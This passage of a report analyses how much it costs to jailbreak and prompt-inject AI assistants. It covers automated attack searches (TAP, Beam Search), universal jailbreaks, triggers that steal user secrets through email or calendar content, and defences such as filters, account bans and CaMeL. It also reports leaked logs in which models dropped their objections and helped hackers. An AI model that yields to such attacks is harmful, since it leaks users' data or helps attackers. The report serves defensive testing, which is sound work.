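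FAR.AI thinks governments could require the standard in their own purchasing and use it to decide which models need closer testing. It suits that purpose because the test is cheap and any developer can run a similar one. Its main drawback is the 75 percent threshold. A jailbreak that works on 70 percent of a domain's requests doesn't count as universal, though it would be nearly as useful to an attacker. Someone with one dangerous question also doesn't need a universal jailbreak, as TAP's successes against Fable 5 show.

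The companies saw an unredacted version of the report before publication and could correct factual errors. Neither the report nor the launch statement includes a reply from any of them. Gleave says that developers in general react very differently to such findings. One may treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another answers that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise developers for assessing these reports in private, with an incentive to play down their severity. FAR.AI is a nonprofit and does not compete with the four companies, but the same article mentions that it tests models for developers before release, and it works with some of the developers whose models it might rank.

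### Open models and newer releases

The first edition leaves out open-weight models, which attackers can run without the developer's filters. FAR.AI plans to add them once it has worked out a fair standard. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it has tested every frontier open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak for the previous version that worked unchanged. Even if every closed model met the Minimal Standard, attackers could use an open-weight model like this one, though it would be less capable.

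All four models on the first leaderboard now have successors. FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appear, but the available results for the newest ones come from tests that don't measure cost. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons requests, the chance is 5.7 percent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, Neon's figure is 6.2 percent, so biology no longer looks better protected than chemistry, at least on this test. Google's model is again easier to break than OpenAI's, but these percentages can't show whether a universal jailbreak of Neon would cost more than the $278 that FAR.AI reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

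A developer can also lower such percentages by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. FAR.AI's ranking does not penalize this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that does, by combining tests of whether refusals hold under common attacks with tests of whether the model still answers harmless questions.

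## Why the cases give such different costs

In published studies, breaking a guardrail took from 13 to 250,375 queries and cost from under $10 to more than $14,200. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attackers' goals and in what each study counted.

| Target and attack | Access | Goal | What counts as success | Queries | Dollars | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's three searches | Text for TAP, probabilities for the others | Leak a user's secret | Success rate of the best trigger on 500 unseen conversations | 270 to 250,375 | Under $10 | Queries after the best trigger, labour, product guardrails, monitoring |
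| Gemini 2.5 after training, TAP | Text | Leak a user's secret | As above | 2,160 | About $0.52 (estimate at Gemini 2.0 prices) | As above |
| Published defences on AgentDojo, evolutionary search | Text and filter scores | Make an assistant act for the attacker | One scenario broken within 800 queries | Median of 13 to 110 | Not reported | Failed searches, attacker model, labour |
| Claude Fable 5, TAP | Text | Get a harmful answer | One request, confirmed by four of five judges | At most 24 per request | At most $38 per success (estimate) | Attacker model, judges, labour |
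| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations | Text, no adaptation | Get help with weapons or cyberattacks | One jailbreak that works on 54 of a domain's 72 requests | At least 40,000 per model, for 63 and 18 successes | $58 and $278 per success | Tools, labour, account bans |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, random combinations | Text, no adaptation | As above | As above | At least 40,000 per model, no successes | Above $14,200 (published bound) | As above |

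The AgentDojo row has no dollar figure because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a few days of GPU computing should not count as secure in the way good encryption does.

### One case or many

Query counts depend heavily on how many cases each trigger is tested on. The AgentDojo search used 13 queries to test 13 triggers, each in one scenario. Google tested each trigger on 25 to 50 conversations, so the 2,700 queries TAP took to find its best trigger for stealing passport numbers by email covered only 54 to 108 triggers. Google's search used about 200 times as many queries as the AgentDojo search but tested only four to eight times as many triggers.

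The extra queries make the trigger reusable. An attacker who writes a new trigger for every scenario, at 13 queries each, will have used 2,700 queries after about 208 scenarios. Beyond that point, the reusable trigger takes fewer queries. The comparison is only illustrative, since the two studies attacked different models with different goals.

A universal jailbreak is the equivalent for someone with many forbidden requests. FAR.AI's random search made at least 40,000 attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found 18 universal jailbreaks, or one for about every 2,200 attempts. TAP needed a similar number of queries, 2,700, for its injection trigger, but the jailbreak cost $278 and the trigger about 65 cents at list price because the price per query was so different. FAR.AI paid up to 12.5 cents per attempt on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model that can write long answers. A query to Gemini 2.0 Flash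 cost about 0.024 cents on the assumptions used earlier, roughly 500 times less.

The cost also depends on how the attacker budgets. Timm and colleagues put the modelled cost of a universal cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro at $581 for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests before testing it fully, and at $6,200 for one who skips the screening. The model, its safeguards and the available jailbreaks are the same in both cases.

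### Feedback, search method and safeguards

A graded score should make a search cheaper than a yes-or-no score, because the attacker can learn from failed attempts. Yet the longest search in the table used a graded score. It was a Beam Search run in which the attacker tried to steal a password reset token through a calendar event, using a trigger in JSON format. All three of Google's attacks faced this setting:

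| Attack | Feedback | Queries to the best trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Text | 1,080 | 99.6% |
| Actor-critic | Log-probability | 270 | 29.2% |
| Beam Search | Log-probability | 250,375 | 10.0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the three attacks' success rates as similar overall, but in this case they differed widely. All three attacks had the same target and goal, so the highest cost reflects Beam Search's weakness in this setting rather than Gemini's strength. The lowest cost is also a poor measure of difficulty, because the actor-critic attack stopped improving after 270 queries with a mediocre trigger.

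The actor-critic score shows why probabilities can be poor feedback. It averages the log-probability of each token in the harmful function call, then subtracts the same average for a refusal. Suppose the call has 20 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of one in 10,000 and each of the others 99 percent. The average is still high, equivalent to about 63 percent per token, but the chance of the whole call is less than one in 10,000. The score also penalises differences in spacing or quotation marks that would not stop the attack. Shi and colleagues tried several alternatives, including summing the log-probabilities and using only the lowest one, but none made the search noticeably more efficient.

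The safeguards also differ between the studies. Google attacked the core model without the guardrails of the public product. FAR.AI and AI4I used paid services, so their attacks had to get past whatever filters the provider applied. Developers can't enforce such filters on a model that people download, which may be one reason Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

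A model's reasoning setting can also change the cost of an attack. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and they ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest reasoning level available. Breaking the same models might cost less at a lower level.

### How Fable 5 could fail one test and pass the other

TAP got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 on 5 percent of requests, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because TAP generates a new prompt for every request. Its 393 successes could have come from 393 different prompts, and AI4I did not test whether any of those prompts worked on a second request.

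FAR.AI's screening would also discard an attack with a 5 percent success rate. To pass the first stage, a combination has to work on at least four of eight requests. If each request had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a combination would pass about once in 2,700 tries. Succeeding on 54 of 72 requests would be practically impossible.

The studies also tested different kinds of requests. AI4I's list includes misinformation and bad advice, while FAR.AI's covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Both lists include cybersecurity, where TAP succeeded on 0.6 percent of requests to Fable 5.

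The two studies agree on fixed attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, in the AI4I results, attacks that used a language model to rewrite each request produced 97 percent of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5. The fixed disguises produced only 17 in almost 47,000 attempts. FAR.AI's combinations were more elaborate, but they were also fixed in advance.

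Neither study ran an adaptive search for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so the $14,200 figure is weak evidence of what an adaptive attack would cost.

### Counting the searches that failed

The AgentDojo medians cover only successful searches, which makes the most resistant combinations seem to take far fewer queries to break than they do. Against GPT-5 Mini protected by the PIGuard filter, the search succeeded in 49 percent of scenarios, with a median of 82 queries. In the other 51 percent, it could use up to 800 queries without succeeding.

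A rough correction charges the failures to the successes. If p is the success rate, m the median number of queries in a successful search and L the limit, then

**expected queries per success = (p × m + (1 − p) × L) / p**

For PIGuard this gives (0.49 × 82 + 0.51 × 800) / 0.49, or about 915 queries, eleven times the published median. The correction changes the ranking of the defences as well as the numbers:

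| Defence on GPT-5 Mini | Success rate | Median, successes only | Expected queries per success | Upper limit if every search stops at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58 | 325 | 155 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 38 | 397 | 110 |
| MELON | 71% | 110 | 437 | 310 |
| PIGuard | 49% | 82 | 915 | 335 |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | 976 | 313 |

By median cost, Prompt Sandwiching makes GPT-5 Mini easier to attack than no defence does, and MELON is the most expensive of these defences to break. When failed attacks are included, Prompt Sandwiching costs the attacker slightly more than no defence, and Spotlighting and PIGuard cost more than twice as much to break as MELON.

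The formula treats the median as the mean, which probably understates the cost because a few long searches would raise the mean. It also assumes that every failed search runs to 800 queries, and that the attacker can move to another scenario, or start again on the same one, with the same chance of success. Someone who needs to break one particular scenario may not have either option, and the search may fail on some scenarios however often the attacker repeats it.

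A sensible attacker would also give up sooner, because Nasr and colleagues found that most searches stop improving after 100 to 200 queries. Half of the successful searches against PIGuard finished within 82 queries, so an attacker who stopped every search there would still succeed about 24.5 percent of the time. Each success would then take at most 82 / 0.245, or about 335 queries. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for each defence, and the figures for MELON, PIGuard and Spotlighting are nearly the same. Part of the 915 therefore comes from the researchers' choice of an 800-query limit.

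Google's query counts have a related problem, since they only cover the queries up to the best trigger found, even when that trigger is poor. In the calendar setting used to compare defences, TAP took 4,320 queries to find a trigger that always worked against the undefended Gemini 2.0. Against Gemini with the added warning, it took only 1,080 queries to find its best trigger, but that trigger worked just 10.8 percent of the time. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that the warning made the attack easier.

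Mehrotra and colleagues avoided this bias in their tests of TAP by averaging queries over all searches, including failures. Dividing that average by the success rate gives the queries per success. This is about 17 on GPT-4o and 1,660 on Llama 2, where TAP averaged 66.4 queries and succeeded 4 percent of the time.

### Finding a trigger and reusing it

An attacker pays for a search once, and using the result costs almost nothing. For an injection sent by email,

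**cost per victim = (cost of the search + cost of sending the emails) / number of victims**

In the earlier example, a trigger with a 95 percent success rate produced 1,900 victims from 100,000 emails, so a $10 search costs about half a cent per victim. Likewise, a universal jailbreak that costs $278 and gets answers to 50 questions works out to less than $6 per question.

A patch limits how long the attacker can benefit. If Google blocked the trigger after 1,000 emails, the same search would yield only 19 victims, at about 53 cents each. An attacker who needed continuous access to Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to find a new $278 jailbreak every week would pay almost $14,500 a year. But a patch doesn't affect an attacker who already has what they wanted, and one search may find several different jailbreaks to hold in reserve. Near-duplicates are less useful as reserves, since one patch may block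 them all.

The developer also has to know about the jailbreak, and a criminal has no reason to report one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find.

An attacker can search again after a developer blocks a known trigger. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, a new search still cost only about 52 cents. The training protected email better than the calendar, perhaps because Shi and colleagues included attacks on the email function in the training data but left out the calendar function. A patch can therefore leave an attacker with a cheap alternative that the developer did not train against.

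### Making the search more expensive

Providers can make a search harder without changing the model, for example by hiding probabilities and filter scores, which leaves the attacker with only text replies or simple refusals. The benefit is limited because TAP did well with text alone, and random changes produced nearly half of the gain in the fine-tuning attack on Gemini.

Rate limits slow the attacker down, and account bans cost money. Suppose a provider allows ten queries a minute and closes an account after 20 flagged queries. Suppose also that half of the attacker's queries are flagged and each new account costs $5.

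| Search | Queries | Time on one account at a time | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median AgentDojo search, undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | About 1 minute | 1 | $5 |
| Full TAP search on one request to Fable 5 | 24 | About 2 minutes | 1 | $5 |
| TAP on the retrained Gemini 2.5 | 2,160 | 3.6 hours | 54 | $270 |
| Longest Beam Search | 250,375 | 17 days | 6,260 | $31,300 |

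With these invented but plausible figures, the cost of the search against Gemini 2.5 rises from 52 cents to about $270, even though the model is no harder to fool. Bans add little to the cost of a short search, so they work best against attackers who need a reusable trigger or a universal jailbreak and offer little protection against someone with a single harmful request. They also do nothing against an attacker who develops the text on an open model and sends only the finished version.

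A provider can't make the limit very strict, because filters also flag innocent users. Google set its perplexity filter to flag 1 percent of harmless material. At that rate, a customer who sent 2,000 ordinary requests would get about 20 flags and lose the account in this example. Looking at the pattern across many queries is more useful, since few ordinary customers send hundreds of variations on one forbidden request.

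In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against filters deployed at Anthropic and OpenAI for a few hundred dollars in queries. That figure excludes months of development. The search also raised a great many flags, but the institute's accounts were exempt from bans. The institute recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each interaction separately. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that one form of this monitoring, grouping queries into clusters, will not be enough.

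### Whether real attackers search

All of these costs assume an attacker who runs a search. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by the security group Cisco Talos in August 2026, analyzes prompt logs that hackers accidentally left exposed while using AI coding tools. It reports no sophisticated techniques for getting around guardrails. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Other users split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, and one switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models.

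In one case, a user with little programming knowledge had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool. In another, a model warned that a mass mailing was close to phishing, then dropped the objection after the user made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. Neither user needed an optimised prompt, so getting past the guardrail took only a few minutes of typing.

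The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so they are not a representative sample. A skilled attacker running an automated search might leave no such trace. The logs also mostly concern programming and security work, where a criminal's request can look like a professional's. Requests for help with biological weapons have fewer innocent explanations and face stricter filters, so simply claiming to have permission may not work. Cisco Talos gives no success rate, and the logs cannot show how often attackers use searches to prepare injections.

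Still, judging from the logs, many attackers seem to use a search only if nothing easier works, and attacking another model may be easier. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users can shop around. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for a task, an attacker can pay $58 for a jailbreak there, regardless of what one for Fable 5 would cost. An attacker who uses injections has less choice, because the victim decides which assistant reads the email. The cost of breaking that assistant is therefore a better guide to the victim's risk.

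## What a convincing test of a defence requires

Researchers disagree about what a test should measure. Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker with ample resources can break a defence at all. In their view, no experiment can prove a defence robust. It can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result means little unless the testers tried as hard as they could to break the defence.

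Google and FAR.AI care how much it costs to break a defence. Shi and colleagues point out that formal guarantees against the worst possible attack exist only for small models in toy settings. For a model like Gemini, better security therefore usually means making attacks harder and more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that every frontier model has a price to break, and that a higher price means a better-defended model. An attacker whom one model refuses may give up, attract attention or find a weaker model. FAR.AI wants attackers to give up or attract attention before they find a weaker model.

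Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, called a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks "effectively worthless". He was responding in January 2025 to Google's account of its automated attacks. An attacker looks for the attacks that still work and needs only one to steal the data.

### When price matters and when one success is enough

Raising the cost of an attack stops an attacker only if the new cost exceeds what they can spend or expect to gain. Making TAP's search on the retrained Gemini 2.5 ten times as expensive would raise its cost from 52 cents to $5.20, which would deter almost nobody. The same tenfold increase would raise the cost of a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro from $278 to $2,780. That might stop someone acting alone on a whim, but not an organised group.

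A tenfold rise in the number of queries can matter even when each one is cheap, because a provider may notice the search. Suppose each query has a probability q of getting the attacker caught, and that being caught ends the attack. Then

**chance of completing a search of N queries = (1 − q)^N**

If each query has a one-in-a-thousand chance, q, of ending the search, an attacker completes a 24-query search 98 percent of the time and a 240-query search 79 percent of the time. The chance falls to about 12 percent for 2,160 queries and practically zero for 21,600. A longer search, like an account ban, therefore mainly hinders attackers who need a reusable trigger.

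Willison's objection is strongest when the first success does all the damage. Suppose an attacker wants a secret merger plan and can send the company's assistant 300 different emails. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of working, at least one will work about 95 percent of the time. The same protection helps much more when harm grows with the number of victims. In the earlier example of 100,000 emails, cutting a trigger's success rate from 95 to 1 percent would reduce the number of victims from 1,900 to 20.

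But that calculation assumes the filter stops 99 percent of the copies of every trigger. A test on a fixed set of attacks instead measures the share of different texts that the filter stops. If five of 500 texts get through, an attacker can discard the other 495 and send the five to everyone. The filter might then protect hardly anybody, so Willison's objection can apply to mass attacks too.

The yes-or-no question is useful for testing a developer's claim that a defence stops injections, since one reliable attack refutes the claim. It is less useful for choosing between products. The testers broke every system Davies described, so all of them would get the same verdict. The price of breaking each system does distinguish them, but it depends on which attacks the testers chose. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave says FAR.AI's leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible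 test, so a better attacker might pay much less than the listed price.

### Testing a filter that reports 1 percent

Suppose a company that sells a filter for email assistants tests it on 500 published injections. Five work, so the company reports that only 1 percent of attacks get past the filter. The invented results below show what further tests could reveal. For the searches and the human attackers, the figure is the share of 500 unseen conversations in which their best trigger works.

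| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 500 published injections, filter on | 1% succeed |
| The same injections, filter off | 4% succeed |
| Best trigger from searches with the filter off, then sent through the filter | 35% |
| One TAP search with the filter on | 22% |
| Three search methods with the filter on, five runs each | 71% |
| Two people attacking for a week | 88% |
| Harmless emails that the filter blocks | 6% |
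| Ordinary tasks completed, filter off and on | 81% and 66% |

The second row shows that only 20 of the 500 injections worked on the unprotected assistant, so the filter stopped just 15 attacks that would otherwise have worked. Such low success rates without a defence also occur in real tests. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran AgentDojo's 935 standard injections against an assistant built on GPT-5.2. The injections succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with no added defence and between 0.0 and 0.7 percent of the time with various defences, so a test like this can't distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

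Before starting a search, testers should state what the attacker can see and how many queries are allowed. A 22 percent success rate after 200 queries indicates a much weaker defence than the same rate after 20,000. Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the filter works. If anyone can download the filter, the attacker should also get its confidence scores, as in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

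The search should then run with the filter on, because otherwise its scores don't reflect what gets past the filter. Testers should also try triggers found with the filter off against the filtered system. In the example, these succeed 35 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for triggers found with the filter on, which suggests that the filter gives the search a misleading signal, as some defences of Gemini 2.0 did. Without this check, the testers would understate what an attacker could already achieve. Shi and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues recommended this kind of check for image classifiers in 2019.

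A convincing test uses several search methods, because each can miss triggers that another might find, and repeats the runs, because any single run can fail by chance. If a single run has a 30 percent chance of finding a strong trigger, five independent runs have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one.

When testers pick the best trigger from 15 runs, its score may be partly due to luck. They should therefore measure it again on conversations they did not use to choose it.

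Testers should also plot the success rate against the number of queries instead of reporting one number. For example, the best trigger found so far might work 9 percent of the time after 500 queries, 40 percent after 2,000 and 71 percent after 4,000, and then stop improving. If the curve is still rising when the queries run out, the test was too short. When each search attacks a single case, the plot should show the share of all searches that have succeeded so far. The median number of queries among successful searches leaves out the failures, which makes a resistant defence look easy to break.

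Each side of the dispute can use such a plot. Its highest point shows how badly the defence fails against a patient attacker, which is what Nasr and colleagues want to know. Google and FAR.AI are interested in the cost of an attack, which is the number of queries needed to reach a given success rate multiplied by the price per query. Willison cares most about where the curve first rises above zero.

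Human attackers are worth including because they can question the set-up as well as the wording. In the example, the two attackers discover that the filter never checks calendar invitations. The searches couldn't have found this, because they only changed the text of emails. Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to attack their own defence by hand, since inventors are often best placed to find its weaknesses. The researchers also ask them to release their code with a simple way for others to try attacks.

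Testers also need to check the judge. For injections, software can check whether the assistant took the forbidden action, but even this check can give the wrong result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an AgentDojo travel task in which the assistant quotes hotel reviews word for word. The quotation matches the text that the software looks for, so the software wrongly records a successful attack.

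Jailbreak tests usually need a model as the judge, and people should label a sample of its verdicts. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 attempts, with two people independently labelling a fifth of them, and then re-examined every case where the judge and the humans disagreed. The judge had wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of real ones. With error rates like these, a tester can correct the result:

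**true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)**

Correcting for the judge's errors raises a reported success rate of 20 percent to about 24 percent. The same correction turns a reported rate of 1 percent into a negative number, because a judge that wrongly counts 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes would produce a rate of about 2 percent even if no attack had worked. That judge can't confirm a claim of 1 percent. A panel of judges can reduce these errors, but its verdicts need the same check.

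The last two rows of the table show how the protection affects ordinary users. Someone who receives 50 harmless emails a day would lose three of them. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the filter blocks about 600 harmless messages for every attack it catches. Shi and colleagues consider even a 1 percent false-alarm rate high. If complaints led the company to relax the filter, it would have to repeat the attacks at the new setting, because the earlier results would no longer apply.

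### The cost of testing properly

At 5,000 queries each, the 15 searches with the filter on would take 75,000 queries. That would cost $18 at the earlier estimate of 0.024 cents per query to Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about $9,400 at 12.5 cents, the most that FAR.AI paid per attempt on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two people working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $8,000. On a cheap model, labour is therefore nearly all of the cost, even before counting the work of adapting the search methods to the filter.

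Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could automate this adaptation. In 2026, *Claudini* showed that AI agents can design attack algorithms themselves. This replaces some specialist labour with computing, so a small company has less excuse for testing only against old attacks. *Claudini* argues that such AI-designed attacks should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

The agents still need experts to decide what the attacker can see, check that a high score reflects a real attack and look for weaknesses outside the search's set-up. Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to start from. They also worked with full access to open models, which an outsider testing a closed product doesn't have. Attackers can use agents to save on expert labour too, so an attack price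 that includes this labour may fall even if the defence stays the same.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sorts defences against injection into three levels. Model-level defences retrain the model, and input-level defences filter or rearrange its input. System-level defences put limits around the model so that a successful attack does less damage. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a system-level defence.

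CaMeL divides the assistant's work between two models and a piece of ordinary software. Suppose a user asks it to send the invoice mentioned in their latest email to their accountant:

1. A planner model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, find the name of the invoice, fetch that file and send it to the accountant.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the name of the invoice. It can't use any tools.
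3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

If the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger, the planner never reads it and so can't add that step to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control flow integrity, which means the attacker can't change which actions the program contains or the order and conditions in which they run.

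The attacker can still try to change the data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which make the assistant do a different task, from attacks on data flow, which give it false information for the right task. In the example, the email could cause the quarantined model to return the name of a confidential file, and the program would send that file to the accountant unless a policy stopped it.

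Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their tests because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Even a long search can't influence a plan that the planner wrote without seeing the trigger. They also warned that these defences suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness, and suggested testing these defences on tasks where the right actions depend on what the assistant reads. So CaMeL's absence from the list of broken defences doesn't mean it survived the same attacks.

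*The LLMbda Calculus* includes a task of the kind they suggested, in which the user tells the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program to carry out whatever instructions the file contained. With CaMeL's policy checks turned off, this gave control back to the attacker. Attacks in another category also succeeded, including 138 of 141 on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply.

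Choi and colleagues tested data-flow attacks, which disguise the attacker's text as information that the assistant has reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender. They ran 108 of these attacks against GPT-5.2 with several defences:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
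| Progent, which restricts actions by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Without any policies, CaMeL's separation of the two models let through 25.0 percent of the attacks. Adding ordinary policies lowered this only to 23.1 percent because of a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from untrusted text, the software lost the label marking the value as untrusted, so the policies didn't apply to it. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. A sound design can still fail through a mistake in its code, so testers have to attack the working program as well as study the design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the interpreter inherits features of Python that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

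Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks. By the rule of three, this result alone is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.8 percent. But strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as untrusted text determining which branch of the program runs, which is a reason to expect it to stop attacks outside the sample too. However, the assistant completes only about 42 percent as many tasks in strict mode as it would without a defence. That may be acceptable for an assistant that handles bank transfers, but few people would use a general assistant that failed at most of what they asked.

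Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all injections on AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Choi and colleagues used the strictest setting and extended the policies to cover the assistant's final answer, which may explain much of the difference. Researchers who make claims about CaMeL's security or usefulness therefore have to state which policies were on, just as they have to state a filter's false-alarm rate.

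The design is harder to apply to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. In Foerster and colleagues' version, the average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. The assistant kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models, but a deceptive web page could still steer it into the wrong branch of its plan. Policies help less here, because a click at the same position might log the user in on one screen and delete data on another.

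Testers of these designs should search for texts that change the quarantined model's answers, and choose tasks in which a wrong answer does harm. Searching for a text that adds a new action is of little use except to find bugs. Choi and colleagues used prepared attacks and didn't optimise them against each defence, so the 25.0 percent for CaMeL without policies could rise under a search.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* offers a simpler restriction. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an assistant should have at most two of three powers in one session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Google's test gave Gemini all three, since it read an outsider's email, knew the user's passport number and could send messages. Removing any one would have prevented the theft.

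Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls this rule the best practical advice available, but doesn't share Nasr and colleagues' hope that better testing will soon lead to reliable defences. He had also welcomed CaMeL as an exception to years of slow progress. Both approaches limit what a successful injection can do, so they protect better than a filter does against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

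For tasks that need all three powers, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. Approval only helps if the person can tell what they are approving. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, coding assistants asked the user before accepting malicious code into a project. But forged data had already misled the assistants, so the reasoning they showed the user made the code look safe.
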